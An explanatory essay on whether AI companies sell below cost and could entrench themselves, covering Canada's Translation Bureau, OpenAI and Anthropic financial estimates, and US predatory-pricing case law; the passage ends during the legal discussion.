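# How predatory pricing and free AI services could entrench their providers

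## The argument that cheap AI could entrench its providers

Predatory pricing means selling below cost in a way that shuts competitors out of a market, usually in the hope of charging more once they have gone. Since 2023 economists, lawyers and journalists have asked whether something like it is happening in artificial intelligence, where companies give many services away or sell them at prices that critics say are below cost. Unlike most products, AI competes with the people who used to do the work as well as with other sellers. The fear is therefore of entrenchment in a broad sense, a position that customers, rivals or governments cannot undo without undue difficulty or expense.

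Suppose an office must publish everything in two languages and employs four translators. Staff start pasting routine memos into a free AI translator. A year later the office buys a cheap subscription and lets the translators go. Two of them change profession, one retires, and the nearest university closes its translation course because nobody applies. Then the AI company doubles its price twice. The office can refuse to pay, but it must still publish in two languages, and nobody on the staff can write the second version or tell whether the machine's version is right.

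The office is invented, but something close to the first half of its story has happened in Canada. *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* (Reevely and Hemmadi, 2025) reported that federal departments' demand for the government's Translation Bureau fell 17% in the fiscal year 2023–24, although departments were writing more than before. The bureau concluded that public servants had gone elsewhere, many of them to free online tools. Its output was 371 million words that year, according to the Government of Canada's *The Translation Bureau*. It fell to about 325 million the next year and about 253 million in 2025–26, though an election slowed the start of 2025–26. *Federal union concerned about planned cuts to Translation Bureau* (CFJC Today, March 2025) described a plan to cut 339 of the bureau's employees, almost a quarter, over five years.

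The precedent for the later price rise is weaker. In 2011 Google replaced the free version of its translation service for software developers with a paid one at $20 per million characters, or about five cents a page, according to API Evangelist's *Paid Version of Google Translate API* (2011). Fifteen years later, Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing* lists $10 per million characters of input and $10 per million of output, which comes to the same $20 if the translation is as long as the original. Other providers might not keep their prices steady. DeepL, a large translation company, may raise subscription fees on 30 days' notice, according to ConductAtlas' analysis of its contract terms, *DeepL Terms and Conditions*.

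### Five premises

The argument that runs from the low price to the trapped office has five steps.

1. AI companies sell their services below cost.
2. The low price drives out rival AI providers and the people who did the same work.
3. Those rivals and people do not return when prices rise.
4. The provider can then impose prices, terms or behaviour that users would once have refused.
5. The people and institutions that have gone include some who could have checked the provider.

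An accusation of predatory pricing depends on the claim that the provider is selling below cost, but much of the harm can occur even if it isn't. If an AI translator is cheaper than a person even at a price that covers all its costs, the translators still leave, the course still closes, and the office is just as exposed. A remedy aimed only at the price would not address this harm.

Whether the translators return depends on how hard it is to rebuild a service or skill after the people who supplied it have left, which economists might call the re-entry cost. This cost can be low. A vice-president of the translators' union told Reevely and Hemmadi that clients who switch to AI tools usually come back within a few months, after finding serious mistakes. The union has an interest in saying so, and these clients had a staffed bureau to come back to. Re-entry becomes much harder when training stops.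 The Translation Bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2024–2025* lists 69 student translators, and the 2025–2026 edition lists 36. One year's drop proves little, and the bureau gave more scholarships to student interpreters over the same period. But the drop fits what *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls anticipatory disinvestment, in which people and firms stop paying to develop a skill once they expect machines to take it over. Through this mechanism, the supply of translators can shrink before low prices put any of them out of work.

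A provider's power to impose new terms also depends on the switching cost, which is what a customer loses in money, time or quality by changing provider. Price is the most visible term, but a provider could also keep customers' documents to train its next model, put advertising in the answers, or change what the system will translate.

The last premise concerns checking capacity, meaning the skills, staff and institutions that let people judge an AI provider's products and conduct without relying on that provider. Canada's bureau had collected bad translations, including a sign, apparently at a security checkpoint, that asked people in English to put their keys and phones in a bin and in French to put them in the garbage. Anyone who reads French would see the mistake at once, but an office that no longer has any French readers would put up the sign without noticing it.

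### Costs and market power

An AI company's two main expenses are training and inference. Training builds the model, and the company pays for the computing power, data and salaries before its first sale. This is mostly a fixed cost because it doesn't depend on the number of customers. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. It is a variable cost that grows with use, which companies usually measure in tokens, units of text a few characters long.

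Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and one cent to run per answer. If it gives one billion answers in its lifetime, the average answer costs eleven cents, ten of which pay for training. If it gives 100 billion, the average falls to 1.1 cents. If the company charges two cents per answer, it covers the running cost from the first day but recovers the training cost only after ten billion answers. Until then, the price is above the running cost but below the average cost with training included. Much of the legal dispute is over which measure of cost is right.

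The same arithmetic favours large companies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that the average cost per user falls as an AI system gains users, and that few companies can afford the most expensive training. It concludes that a few companies will probably dominate decisions about general-purpose AI. Those companies might hold market power, which is the ability to profitably charge more, or offer a worse service, than competition would allow. A company would need market power to recover its early losses by raising prices later, because otherwise its customers would leave as soon as the price went up.

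Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek applied this reasoning to AI pricing early on, in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023). They studied the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT, and warned that market leaders could price below cost to keep others out and charge a premium later. They pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT free of charge in November 2022, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the computing cost of a chat at "single-digit cents". They considered free access to rival chatbots from Anthropic and Google a clear case of selling below cost, but could not tell whether the price of OpenAI's paid service for developers covered the company's expenses. They also noted that whole businesses were being built on these services and might struggle to switch if prices rose or a provider withdrew access. They conceded that a strategy of eliminating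 competitors is difficult to prove.

Vipra and Korinek were mainly concerned about rival AI companies and businesses that build on AI. They also considered people who do the same work as AI. They wanted rules on liability, licensing and professional ethics to apply equally to AI and human services, so that AI would not win customers by avoiding obligations that human advisers must meet. By 2026 the pricing argument had reached the general press. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) compared AI companies to Amazon and Uber, which attracted customers with low prices and later had to charge enough to make a profit.

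### Low prices as ordinary competition

Most low prices have an innocent explanation. Sellers cut prices to win customers from each other, to introduce a new product, or because their own costs have fallen, and buyers gain in each case. In June 2026 Google cut the monthly price of its entry-level AI plan by three dollars, to $4.99, while OpenAI was considering cuts of its own. PYMNTS reported this in *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026), whose title sums up the opposing view. Even Axios, which expects customers to end up paying more in total, noted that more efficient inference had lowered the cost of generating text.

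Goldstein and Salib (2026), a philosopher and a law professor, give the fullest version of this view in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They argue that an AI company could not hold on to market power even if it briefly won some, because the world's best model, though enormously expensive to build, is cheap to match six months later. Their main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose V3 model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4 after a training run that cost about a twentieth as much. They acknowledge that this figure leaves out DeepSeek's earlier research. On their view, a company that ruined all its rivals and then raised prices would soon face new competitors.

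Events since 2023 mostly support their view on this point. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of the market for running language models, OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% in about three years, and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% in 18 months. The two camps also disagree less than their titles suggest. Vipra and Korinek expected concentration among the most capable models and intense competition just behind them, so the disagreement is largely over how much a customer loses by using the second-best model.

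Low prices also benefit people who would never have paid for the human service. A tenant who cannot read a letter from the landlord, for example, would not have hired a translator. A free AI service replaces guesswork or a favour from a bilingual neighbour, and takes no work from a professional. A rule that forced every AI service to charge its full cost would harm these users first.

### What competition can and cannot cure

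How much competition protects the office depends on whether the office has come to rely on one company, a few companies, or AI in general.

Dependence on one company is the easiest to escape. If the office's supplier doubles its price and a comparable service costs half as much, the office can switch. Many firms seem to be doing so. Sherwood News describes businesses that switch to whichever model is cheapest that day. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) reported that firms were turning to Chinese and open-source models to stretch their budgets. Some of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone may download and run their trained parameters, which roughly limits what any seller can charge for similar quality.

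Customers who depend on a few companies can switch suppliers only within that small group. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* puts the combined share of the four largest providers at 81%, down from about 95%. If all four have been selling below cost and investors stop covering the losses, they must all raise prices at about the same time, even without conspiring. May Habib, chief executive of the AI company Writer, predicted roughly this to Axios, saying that the model companies would go public and then raise prices "because they have to".

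A small group of providers can also do harm through its terms, regardless of price. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) warns that AI companies moving into finished applications may degrade or deny service to the developers they now compete with. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) formally models when that would be profitable and finds that it can be even without predatory pricing. The model assumes a single dominant provider, but in April 2026 three major providers were selling to businesses, so its results may overstate the danger where customers can switch between them.

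Competition between AI companies does not reduce dependence on AI in general, and may well deepen it. An office that can choose among ten rival AI translators is less dependent on any one of them, but the rivalry also pushes the price of machine translation down towards its cost, and each price cut makes a human translator harder to justify.

Below-cost pricing may matter little in translation. Canada's bureau had 683 translators in March 2026 and had produced about 253 million words over the previous year, or about 370,000 per translator. At five cents a page, Google would charge less than $40 to translate that many words. Even if the true cost were twenty times the price, it would be under $800. The comparison ignores differences in quality and the wages of whoever checks the result, but no plausible correction to the price would make the human translator cheaper for routine text. Price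 could matter far more in work that uses AI heavily. Morales reports that a $200 ChatGPT subscription can cover use that would cost as much as $14,000 at the rates developers pay. Those rates are not the same as OpenAI's costs, but a customer who had to pay anything near them might go back to hiring people.

Goldstein and Salib, who don't expect a monopoly, describe a future in which four AI companies have automated about 6% of a much larger world economy. The companies compete so fiercely that their profit margins are around 1%, similar to a grocery chain's. Customers don't pay monopoly prices, but the economy could hardly function without AI.

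*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a useful test of whether that is a problem, which is whether handing over the work can be reversed in practice and not just on paper. Organisations can keep it reversible by maintaining fallback systems, retaining expertise and rehearsing how to go back. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that competition will leave room for these measures, since organisations that keep people in the loop will lose ground to those that do not. They also think that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people's labour, and that this pressure would weaken as the need declines. Their forecast is about whole societies, which is a much broader matter than one translation budget.

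The Canadian government has meanwhile built its own translation tool, GCtranslate, so no outside company can double the price. The bureau trained the tool on its archive of bilingual texts, and the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026) announced its extension to the whole public service. By the end of June 2026, about a year after its launch, GCtranslate had translated some 380 million words, more than the bureau's professionals had in their last full fiscal year. The Government of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* makes it the default for routine internal text and requires a professional translator to review anything for ministers or the public, a rule the government can keep only as long as it has the translators.

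## Whether AI services are sold below cost

An AI company can charge more for each answer than it costs to generate and still lose billions of dollars a year. Whether the company is selling below cost depends on which costs one counts and whether one averages over paying customers or all users.

### Four measures of cost

Suppose a company spends $2 billion developing a model, which stays on sale for one year and handles 500 trillion tokens in that time. Running the model costs $2 per million tokens, and customers pay $4 per million. Economists and competition lawyers measure the cost in four main ways.

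| Measure | What it counts | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average variable cost | Costs that rise with output | $2 |
| Average avoidable cost | Costs the company would have saved by not producing the output in question | $2, if the company can cancel the computing it doesn't need |
| Long-run average incremental cost | All costs the product adds over its life, including development, but not costs it shares with other products | $5, if $500 million of the development money paid for research that other products also use |
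| Average total cost | All costs, fixed and variable | $6 |

Development costs $4 per million tokens, which accounts for the whole difference between average variable cost and average total cost. The price, also $4, lies between the two. Over the year the company takes in $2 billion and spends $1 billion on running the model, which leaves $1 billion towards its $2 billion development bill. A critic can correctly point to the resulting $1 billion loss, even though the company is also right if it says that customers paid double the running cost of every answer.

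Free use lowers the average price and can push it below the running cost. If the company gives away 40% of the tokens, the average price over all of them drops to $2.40, still above the running cost. If it gives away 60%, the average drops to $1.60, and the company loses money even before counting the development cost. Paying customers are charged $4 in both cases, so someone who looked only at their bills could not tell the two cases apart.

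Average total cost also depends on how long the model stays on sale. If it sold for a second year at the same level of use, the development cost per million tokens would halve and average total cost would fall to $4, equal to the price. If a competitor made the model obsolete after six months, average total cost would rise to $10.

### OpenAI in 2025

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both suggested that each of their models earns back its development cost, and that their companies lose money only because they are already paying for the next model. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) tests this idea on GPT-5, mainly using press reports of OpenAI's finances. The article comes from Epoch AI, a research group that has commercial relationships with both companies. Because OpenAI's finances are available only for the whole company, the estimate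 covers everything it sold between 7 August and 11 December 2025, when GPT-5 and its update GPT-5.1 were its leading models. The figures below are from the 6 March 2026 version, which raised the original estimate of inference costs and lowered the one for sales and marketing.

OpenAI took in about $6 billion over those four months and spent about $4 billion on inference. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, was therefore about 30%. It spent another $1 billion on staff who ran the products, $0.5 billion on sales and marketing, and $0.2 billion on legal and office costs. That left OpenAI roughly breaking even before research and development spending. The estimate leaves out the roughly 20% of revenue that OpenAI reportedly owed to Microsoft, its investor and largest supplier of computing. Including that payment, OpenAI probably made a loss.

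The $4 billion also accounts for free users. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users in 2025, out of more than $8 billion on inference in total, so free users made up between 40% and 50% of the cost. Revenue that year was about $13.1 billion. Paying users as a group therefore brought in almost three times the cost of serving them, a margin of about 66%. Including the cost of free users lowers the margin to about 33%.

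A company can raise its gross margin without spending any less by recording inference for free users as marketing rather than as a cost of revenue. OpenAI reportedly spent $300 million on sales and marketing in 2024 and $2 billion in the first half of 2025. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that the later figure includes inference for free users, which is OpenAI's main form of advertising.

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that they show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it took in. That is well above the cost of serving users in 2025, because much of the money went into models not yet on sale. But research may not explain the whole loss. Sevilla and colleagues had estimated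 research and development at $15 billion for the year. Subtracting that leaves $19 billion in costs, still about $6 billion more than revenue, so either research or the rest of the business cost more than they thought. Microsoft's share of revenue, which they treated as a division of profits rather than a cost, may account for part of the gap.

The accounts also show a net loss of $60.4 billion, but this figure is a poor guide to whether OpenAI's prices cover its costs. An AI company's net loss can include large changes in the value of investors' rights to convert their money into shares. Sevilla and colleagues say such changes reportedly made up half of OpenAI's net loss in the first half of 2025.

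### Anthropic's prospectus and the 85% margin

Anthropic now has the best public accounts of any AI company. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later.

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion, spent $5.6 billion on computing, and made an operating profit of $974 million. In the third quarter revenue rose to $17.0 billion, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company attributing the loss to $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation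 charges, which are unrelated to the cost of AI, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* highlights a much more flattering number, an inference margin of 85%, which means that running the models costs 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. This margin excludes the computing Anthropic uses to train new models, as well as research salaries, marketing and administration. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, used the same figure when discussing Anthropic's prospectus, according to 许's Chinese summary, *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*. SemiAnalysis also gave a "compute margin" of 41% and a margin of nearly 90% on additional revenue. 许 warns against treating these margins as interchangeable or treating any of them as the profit margin of the whole company.

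Whether the 15 cents includes free users matters just as much, since OpenAI's margin for 2025 doubles without them. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted in Tunguz's *Revenue per megawatt*, offers a rough check on the 15-cent figure, though not an independent one, because that figure also comes from SemiAnalysis. He estimates that each megawatt of computing capacity costs $10 million to $15 million and brings Anthropic up to $50 million in revenue, for a margin of 70% to 80%.

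Anthropic's preferred measure divides its revenue by all its spending on computing. The ratio was 2.08 in the second quarter and 1.72 in the third. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company, cautions against converting 1.72 into a gross margin of 42%, because the spending covers more than serving customers. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, notes that it includes training. If Anthropic stopped training, the ratio would rise sharply, but each answer would cost the same to produce.

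The ratio does set an upper limit on the computing cost of Anthropic's answers. Even if every chip had been answering customers in the third quarter, that cost would have been 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic's average price was therefore above the computing cost of its answers, whether or not the 85% is accurate. Average variable cost also includes the fees that Amazon, Google and Microsoft charge for selling Anthropic's models through their cloud marketplaces, because those fees rise with sales. These marketplaces brought in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. But Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter after paying all its operating expenses, including the fees.

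Earlier estimates now look too pessimistic. PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 expected to price AI* (2026) inferred a second-quarter gross margin of about 44%, which would mean direct costs of about 56 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic's prospectus later put the cost of all computing, including training, at 48 cents per dollar.

Epoch AI has compiled comparable figures for Anthropic in 2025 from press reports, and for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, from the documents they published when they sold shares in January 2026. The table shows costs per dollar of revenue, calculated from the sources named.

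| Company and period | Inference computing | All operating costs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $0.33 | $11.56 | Epoch AI |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $0.72 | $5.92 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $0.67 | $2.60 | Sevilla and colleagues; capefearadvisors |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $0.60 | $2.16 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, April–June 2026 | At most $0.48 | $0.92 | Tully; Rijo |
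| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | At most $0.58 | $1.03 | Sacra |

Revenue exceeds the cost of inference in every row but falls short of total operating costs in all but one. By the third quarter of 2026, though, Anthropic's shortfall was only three cents.

### Whether each model pays for itself

The leading AI companies in 2026 do not generally lose money on queries, though critics often say they lose money on every one. The technology analyst Evans (2026) considers it clear that inference has positive gross margins, even though he thinks pricing in the industry is far from settled. The critics' claim may once have been true on average. Tunguz gives Anthropic's gross margin for 2024 as minus 94%, meaning it spent $1.94 on computing for each dollar of revenue. Some queries still lose money, including all those from free users who bring in no advertising revenue.

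The companies reply that each model pays for itself, which is a much stronger claim than saying that inference is profitable. Sevilla and colleagues found that GPT-5 probably did not pay for itself. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch and earned about $2 billion in gross profit in the four months after it. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to recover the development spending, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably surpassed it within three.

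There is no clear way to assign research costs to individual models. Counting the work on OpenAI's earlier reasoning models would make GPT-5's finances look worse, while they would look better if some of the cost were assigned to GPT-6, which probably benefited from the same research.

Anthropic's second quarter of 2026 is better evidence for the companies' view, because its revenue covered the cost of both running its current models and developing their successors. That is more than Altman and Amodei claimed, since they said a company could make money on each model and still lose money every year. But this was only one quarter, and Anthropic had a small operating loss in the next.

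Training is also less of a one-off investment than the usual division into fixed and variable costs suggests. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September 2026 earned more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. If a company must build a new model every few months to keep its customers, development is closer to a recurring expense, even though it doesn't rise with each answer. A cost test that ignores development as money already spent will make such a company look more profitable than it is.

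If investors stopped funding it, a company whose prices don't cover the cost of inference would have to raise them or close. A company whose prices cover inference but not development could keep its prices and cut research, at the risk of losing customers to better models.

### Tokens, subscriptions and free accounts

A company's financial totals cover customers who pay per token, customers who pay a flat fee, and people who pay nothing. A service can be profitable for one group and provided far below cost to another.

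Software developers and large businesses usually pay by the token. According to Sacra, usage-based charges brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Its Opus 5.5 model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Output is more expensive partly because it costs more to produce. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) explains that a model can process a prompt cheaply but must generate its reply one token at a time, and each step uses scarce high-speed memory. Providers spread this cost by grouping requests, so that a single pass through the model's parameters serves many customers. A provider with many customers can therefore sell tokens for less, without a subsidy, than one whose chips are half idle.

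PitchBook concludes that a price list cannot show whether a lower price comes from efficiency or a subsidy. The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* reports that OpenAI has been undercutting Anthropic. At Rippling, which makes human resources software, Anthropic's models did 57% of the engineers' coding work in May and OpenAI's did 16%, but OpenAI's have since overtaken Anthropic's. If running a model costs Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, a rival with similar costs could charge half as much and still easily cover the cost of running its models.

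The evidence of selling below cost is strongest for flat subscriptions. In June 2026 SemiAnalysis bought plans from OpenAI and Anthropic, ran long programming tasks until it hit the weekly limits, and calculated what the same use would cost at the prices developers pay. The use came to about $8,000 a month on the $200 Claude plan and the $14,000 mentioned earlier on the $200 ChatGPT plan.

*OpenAI和Anthropic的订阅模式正在暴露出尖锐的成本压力* (科技刀哥, 2026) gives break-even points for the same test, which can be used to estimate what such use costs the companies. Anthropic stops making money on its $200 plan when a customer uses about 10% of the allowance, and OpenAI when a customer uses about 5.7%. Both amounts are worth about $800 at developers' prices, so SemiAnalysis must have assumed that serving the tokens costs about a quarter of the list price. On that assumption, a customer who used the whole allowance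 would cost Anthropic about $2,000 a month and OpenAI about $3,500, far more than the $200 fee.

Few customers use their whole allowance, and whether a plan loses money overall depends on how many do. Imagine ten people on the Claude plan, each paying $200 a month, for a total of $2,000. Nine of them use 5% of their allowance and cost $100 each to serve, half what they pay. If the tenth uses the whole allowance, the total cost is $2,900 and the plan loses money. If the tenth uses half, the total cost is $1,900 and the plan makes a small profit.

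AI agents are making heavy use easier. An agent that works through a task in many steps can use a thousand times as many tokens as a single exchange with a chatbot, according to 科技刀哥. A plan that was profitable when customers typed questions may lose money once they leave agents running overnight. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, repeated the SemiAnalysis test in October on plans from nine companies and still found subscriptions "highly subsidized". They think the subsidy can make sense as marketing. Generously resetting usage limits helped OpenAI win programmers, and the pressure made Anthropic drop several planned cuts to its allowances.

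How much this matters to Anthropic depends on the size of its subscription business. Megalaa and colleagues put it at roughly 10% of revenue, but Sacra's summary of the prospectus gives $6.9 billion, or 21%, for the first nine months of 2026. The second figure is probably more reliable because it is based on the company's accounts.

A free account has a price of zero, which is below any positive measure of cost. It is harder to decide whether to judge the account alone or together with the paid service it advertises. Taken together, OpenAI's free and paid services covered their inference costs in 2025. Advertising could allow free accounts to cover their own inference costs. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that ads in ChatGPT could earn OpenAI between $2 billion and $15 billion a year without any new users, while inference for free users cost about $4 billion in 2025.

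Company-wide figures can hide a product that loses money, as with Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. OpenAI used it to start a social network of short AI-made videos. Sevilla and colleagues estimate very roughly that people generated 330 million videos, which cost OpenAI about $250 million, and that the app brought in very little. OpenAI's overall gross margin hardly moved, but a rival that sold only AI video would have faced a competitor charging far less than cost.

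### Computing from investors and on long contracts

All these estimates take the price that AI companies pay for computing as given, but these companies' suppliers are often also their investors. According to capefearadvisors, payments to Microsoft were about 81% of OpenAI's direct cost of providing its services in 2025. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all invest in Anthropic, supply its computing and compete with it.

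An investor might sell computing cheaply to a company it partly owns. Suppose the computing for the invented model would cost $5 per million tokens on the open market, but an investor provides it for $2. The price of $4 is then twice the company's own cost but $1 below the market cost. The investor gives up $3 per million tokens, perhaps hoping that its shares will gain more than that. The company's accounts would show a healthy margin, and a rival without such an investor couldn't match the price. Google raises a similar problem without an outside investor, because it runs its Gemini models on its own chips in its own data centres and can decide what to charge itself.

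Long contracts make it harder to say which costs are variable. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and about half of that is due before 2031. When Tully examined the October version of the prospectus, the main contracts came to $630 billion, and Anthropic could not cancel 70% of that amount even if it left the capacity unused. Other contracts are much easier to end. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX up to $3.1 billion a month for computing, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

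Suppose the company in the example processes 400 trillion of its tokens under a fixed computing contract, at $1.75 per million, and the other 100 trillion on computing rented at short notice, at $3 per million. The average is still $2. If the company served 100 trillion fewer tokens, it would cancel the rented computing and save $3 per million. Cutting output further would save almost nothing, because the company must pay for the fixed contract anyway. A price of $2.50 would therefore be above average variable cost but below the avoidable cost of the last 100 trillion tokens.

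Anthropic was in a similar position in the third quarter of 2026, when short-term contracts made up $5.0 billion of its $9.9 billion spending on computing. The short-term spending is a variable cost on almost any definition. The longer contracts are fixed from month to month, but Anthropic signs them because it expects more use, so over several years they are variable too. Treating them as fixed would make almost any price look high enough to cover variable cost. It would also ignore that a company can use spare capacity to train its next model.

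Fixed contracts could also lead to very low prices without any plan to exclude rivals. If Anthropic had paid for more capacity than its customers needed, selling the spare capacity at almost any price would be better than leaving it idle.

### Costs that fall within the year

The tests so far assume that the cost of running a model stays constant while the company sells it, but in practice it falls very quickly. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, cites estimates of tenfold and 13-fold for the fall in the price of a given level of capability.

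If the running cost in the invented example fell 13-fold in a year, it would drop from $2 per million tokens to about 15 cents. A company that charged $1 from the start would lose a dollar on every million tokens in the first days. Its running cost would fall to $1 after a little over three months and, with steady use, would average about 72 cents over the year. An investigator would therefore find that the price was little more than half of variable cost in the first month but well above it over the whole year.

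A company could therefore price below today's cost simply because it expects the cost to fall, much as a manufacturer prices a new product for the volume it hopes to reach. This is a reasonable defence, but the 13-fold figure probably overstates how much below-cost pricing it can justify. The price estimates measure what customers pay, so a growing subsidy would look like a fall in cost. Some of the fall also comes from newer, smaller models that match the performance of older ones, which doesn't make the older ones much cheaper to run.

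Customers don't wait for prices to fall. The revenue Lorica describes comes mostly from the latest models, so a company keeps replacing models that have become cheap to run with new ones that are still expensive. Companies also pass part of the savings from lower running costs on to buyers. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Sacra, while its spending on computing rose by more than $4 billion.

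## When the law treats a low price as predatory

The provider in the invented example charges $4 per million tokens, which is twice its running cost of $2 but less than its full cost of $6, which includes development. An American court would probably allow this price. It could be illegal in the European Union if the provider were dominant and planned to exclude its competitors. Chinese authorities can choose between statutes that measure cost differently.

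Judges and officials cannot tell from a price cut alone whether a company is trying to win customers or ruin a rival, and a law that punished both kinds of cut would keep prices high. Legal systems therefore require evidence beyond the low price, but they disagree about what that evidence should be.

### The United States

American courts were once much more willing to condemn low prices. In *Utah Pie v. Continental Baking* (1967), the Supreme Court held that a jury could find three national companies liable for using low prices and other tactics to take the frozen pie market in Salt Lake City from a local producer. Many lawyers concluded that a plaintiff needed to show only that a competitor meant harm, or that prices had been falling. Critics objected that prices also fall when competition is working well.

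In 1975 the law professors Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed a test based on costs. In theory, a company has no honest reason to sell an extra unit for less than its marginal cost, the amount that unit adds to total costs. Because accounts rarely show marginal cost, Areeda and Turner used average variable cost instead, and would treat only prices below it as unlawful. The test suits a bakery, which spends much of its money on variable costs such as flour and wages. It is very lenient towards an AI company because it leaves out the $2 billion that the hypothetical provider spends before its first sale.

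The U.S. Supreme Court then began to ask whether predation made business sense. In *Matsushita Electric Industrial Co., Ltd. v. Zenith Radio Corp.* (1986), two American television makers accused 21 Japanese or Japanese-controlled companies of conspiring for about 20 years to sell sets in the United States at a loss, using profits from high prices in Japan. The majority found this implausible because the companies would have had to accept heavy losses for uncertain gains. The companies had also failed to take over the market in two decades, which the majority considered strong evidence that no conspiracy existed. An AI company could similarly argue that the longer it loses money while new competitors keep arriving, the less its losses look like an investment in a future monopoly.

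The test American courts use today comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993), a dispute over cheap cigarettes. In 1980 Liggett had just over 2% of the cigarette market and was close to going out of business. It began selling unbranded cigarettes at about 30% below the price of the well-known brands, and by early 1984 unbranded cigarettes had more than 4% of the market. A fifth of the smokers who switched had been buying from Brown & Williamson, which then introduced its own unbranded cigarettes and offered wholesalers larger rebates than Liggett did. Liggett tried five times to beat the rebates and failed each time.

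Liggett accused Brown & Williamson of selling cheap cigarettes at a loss to force Liggett to raise its own prices, so that fewer smokers would abandon the expensive brands. It did not claim that Brown & Williamson was trying to bankrupt it. After a 115-day trial, a jury awarded Liggett $49.6 million. The trial judge tripled the award, as the law required, but then ruled that Brown & Williamson should have won. The Supreme Court agreed with the judge by six votes to three.

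The majority set two requirements for any plaintiff alleging predatory pricing. The prices must be below "an appropriate measure" of the defendant's costs, and the defendant must have had a reasonable prospect of recoupment, which means earning back the losses later, with interest, by charging more than competition would normally allow. The majority reasoned that a company that sells at a loss and never recoups has simply given its customers a bargain.

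Liggett met the first requirement. The majority accepted that a jury could find that Brown & Williamson had sold below cost for about 18 months and had intended the harm Liggett described. But Liggett could not show recoupment. Cheap cigarettes went from 4% of the market to more than 15% in the five years after the price war began, and gained share about twice as fast as before. Their list prices rose, but smokers often paid less than the list price because of coupons and other discounts.

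Brown & Williamson would also have had to share the gains from any price increase with its competitors. With 11% to 12% of the market, it needed the industry to earn about $9 in extra profit for each dollar it had lost. An AI company with a 34% share, the estimate for OpenAI given earlier, would need about $3. The U.S. Supreme Court considered it very unlikely that a company could recover its losses this way but refused to rule it out. That possibility could matter in AI, where a few companies make most of the sales.

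The choice of cost measure is still open. Liggett and Brown & Williamson had both accepted average variable cost, so the Court did not have to rule on it. The legal scholars Hemphill and Weiser argue that plaintiffs may use other measures, such as incremental cost. They also found that the justices had first voted to overturn the ruling against Liggett, but Justice Kennedy changed his mind and wrote the opinion upholding it. Hemphill and Weiser think judges should give little weight to the opinion's general remarks about how implausible predation is.

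Plaintiffs rarely win under this test. *Predatory Pricing*, a study written some years after the cigarette case, found that no plaintiff had won on the merits in a federal court since the ruling. It also reported that economists by then generally agreed that predation could be a rational strategy. Even so, Law360's *Duke Energy Settlement Raises Key Antitrust Questions* (2026) still lists the legal requirements as a price below cost and a dangerous probability of recoupment.

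"Dangerous probability" is the stricter wording, used under the Sherman Act, the main federal law against monopolies. Under that law, the plaintiff must also show that the defendant has monopoly power or is dangerously close to getting it. Liggett had sued under the Robinson-Patman Act, a law against price discrimination that requires only a reasonable possibility of harm to competition. The Robinson-Patman Act covers sales of "commodities", which courts generally take to mean physical goods, so a competitor of an AI company would probably have to sue under the Sherman Act.

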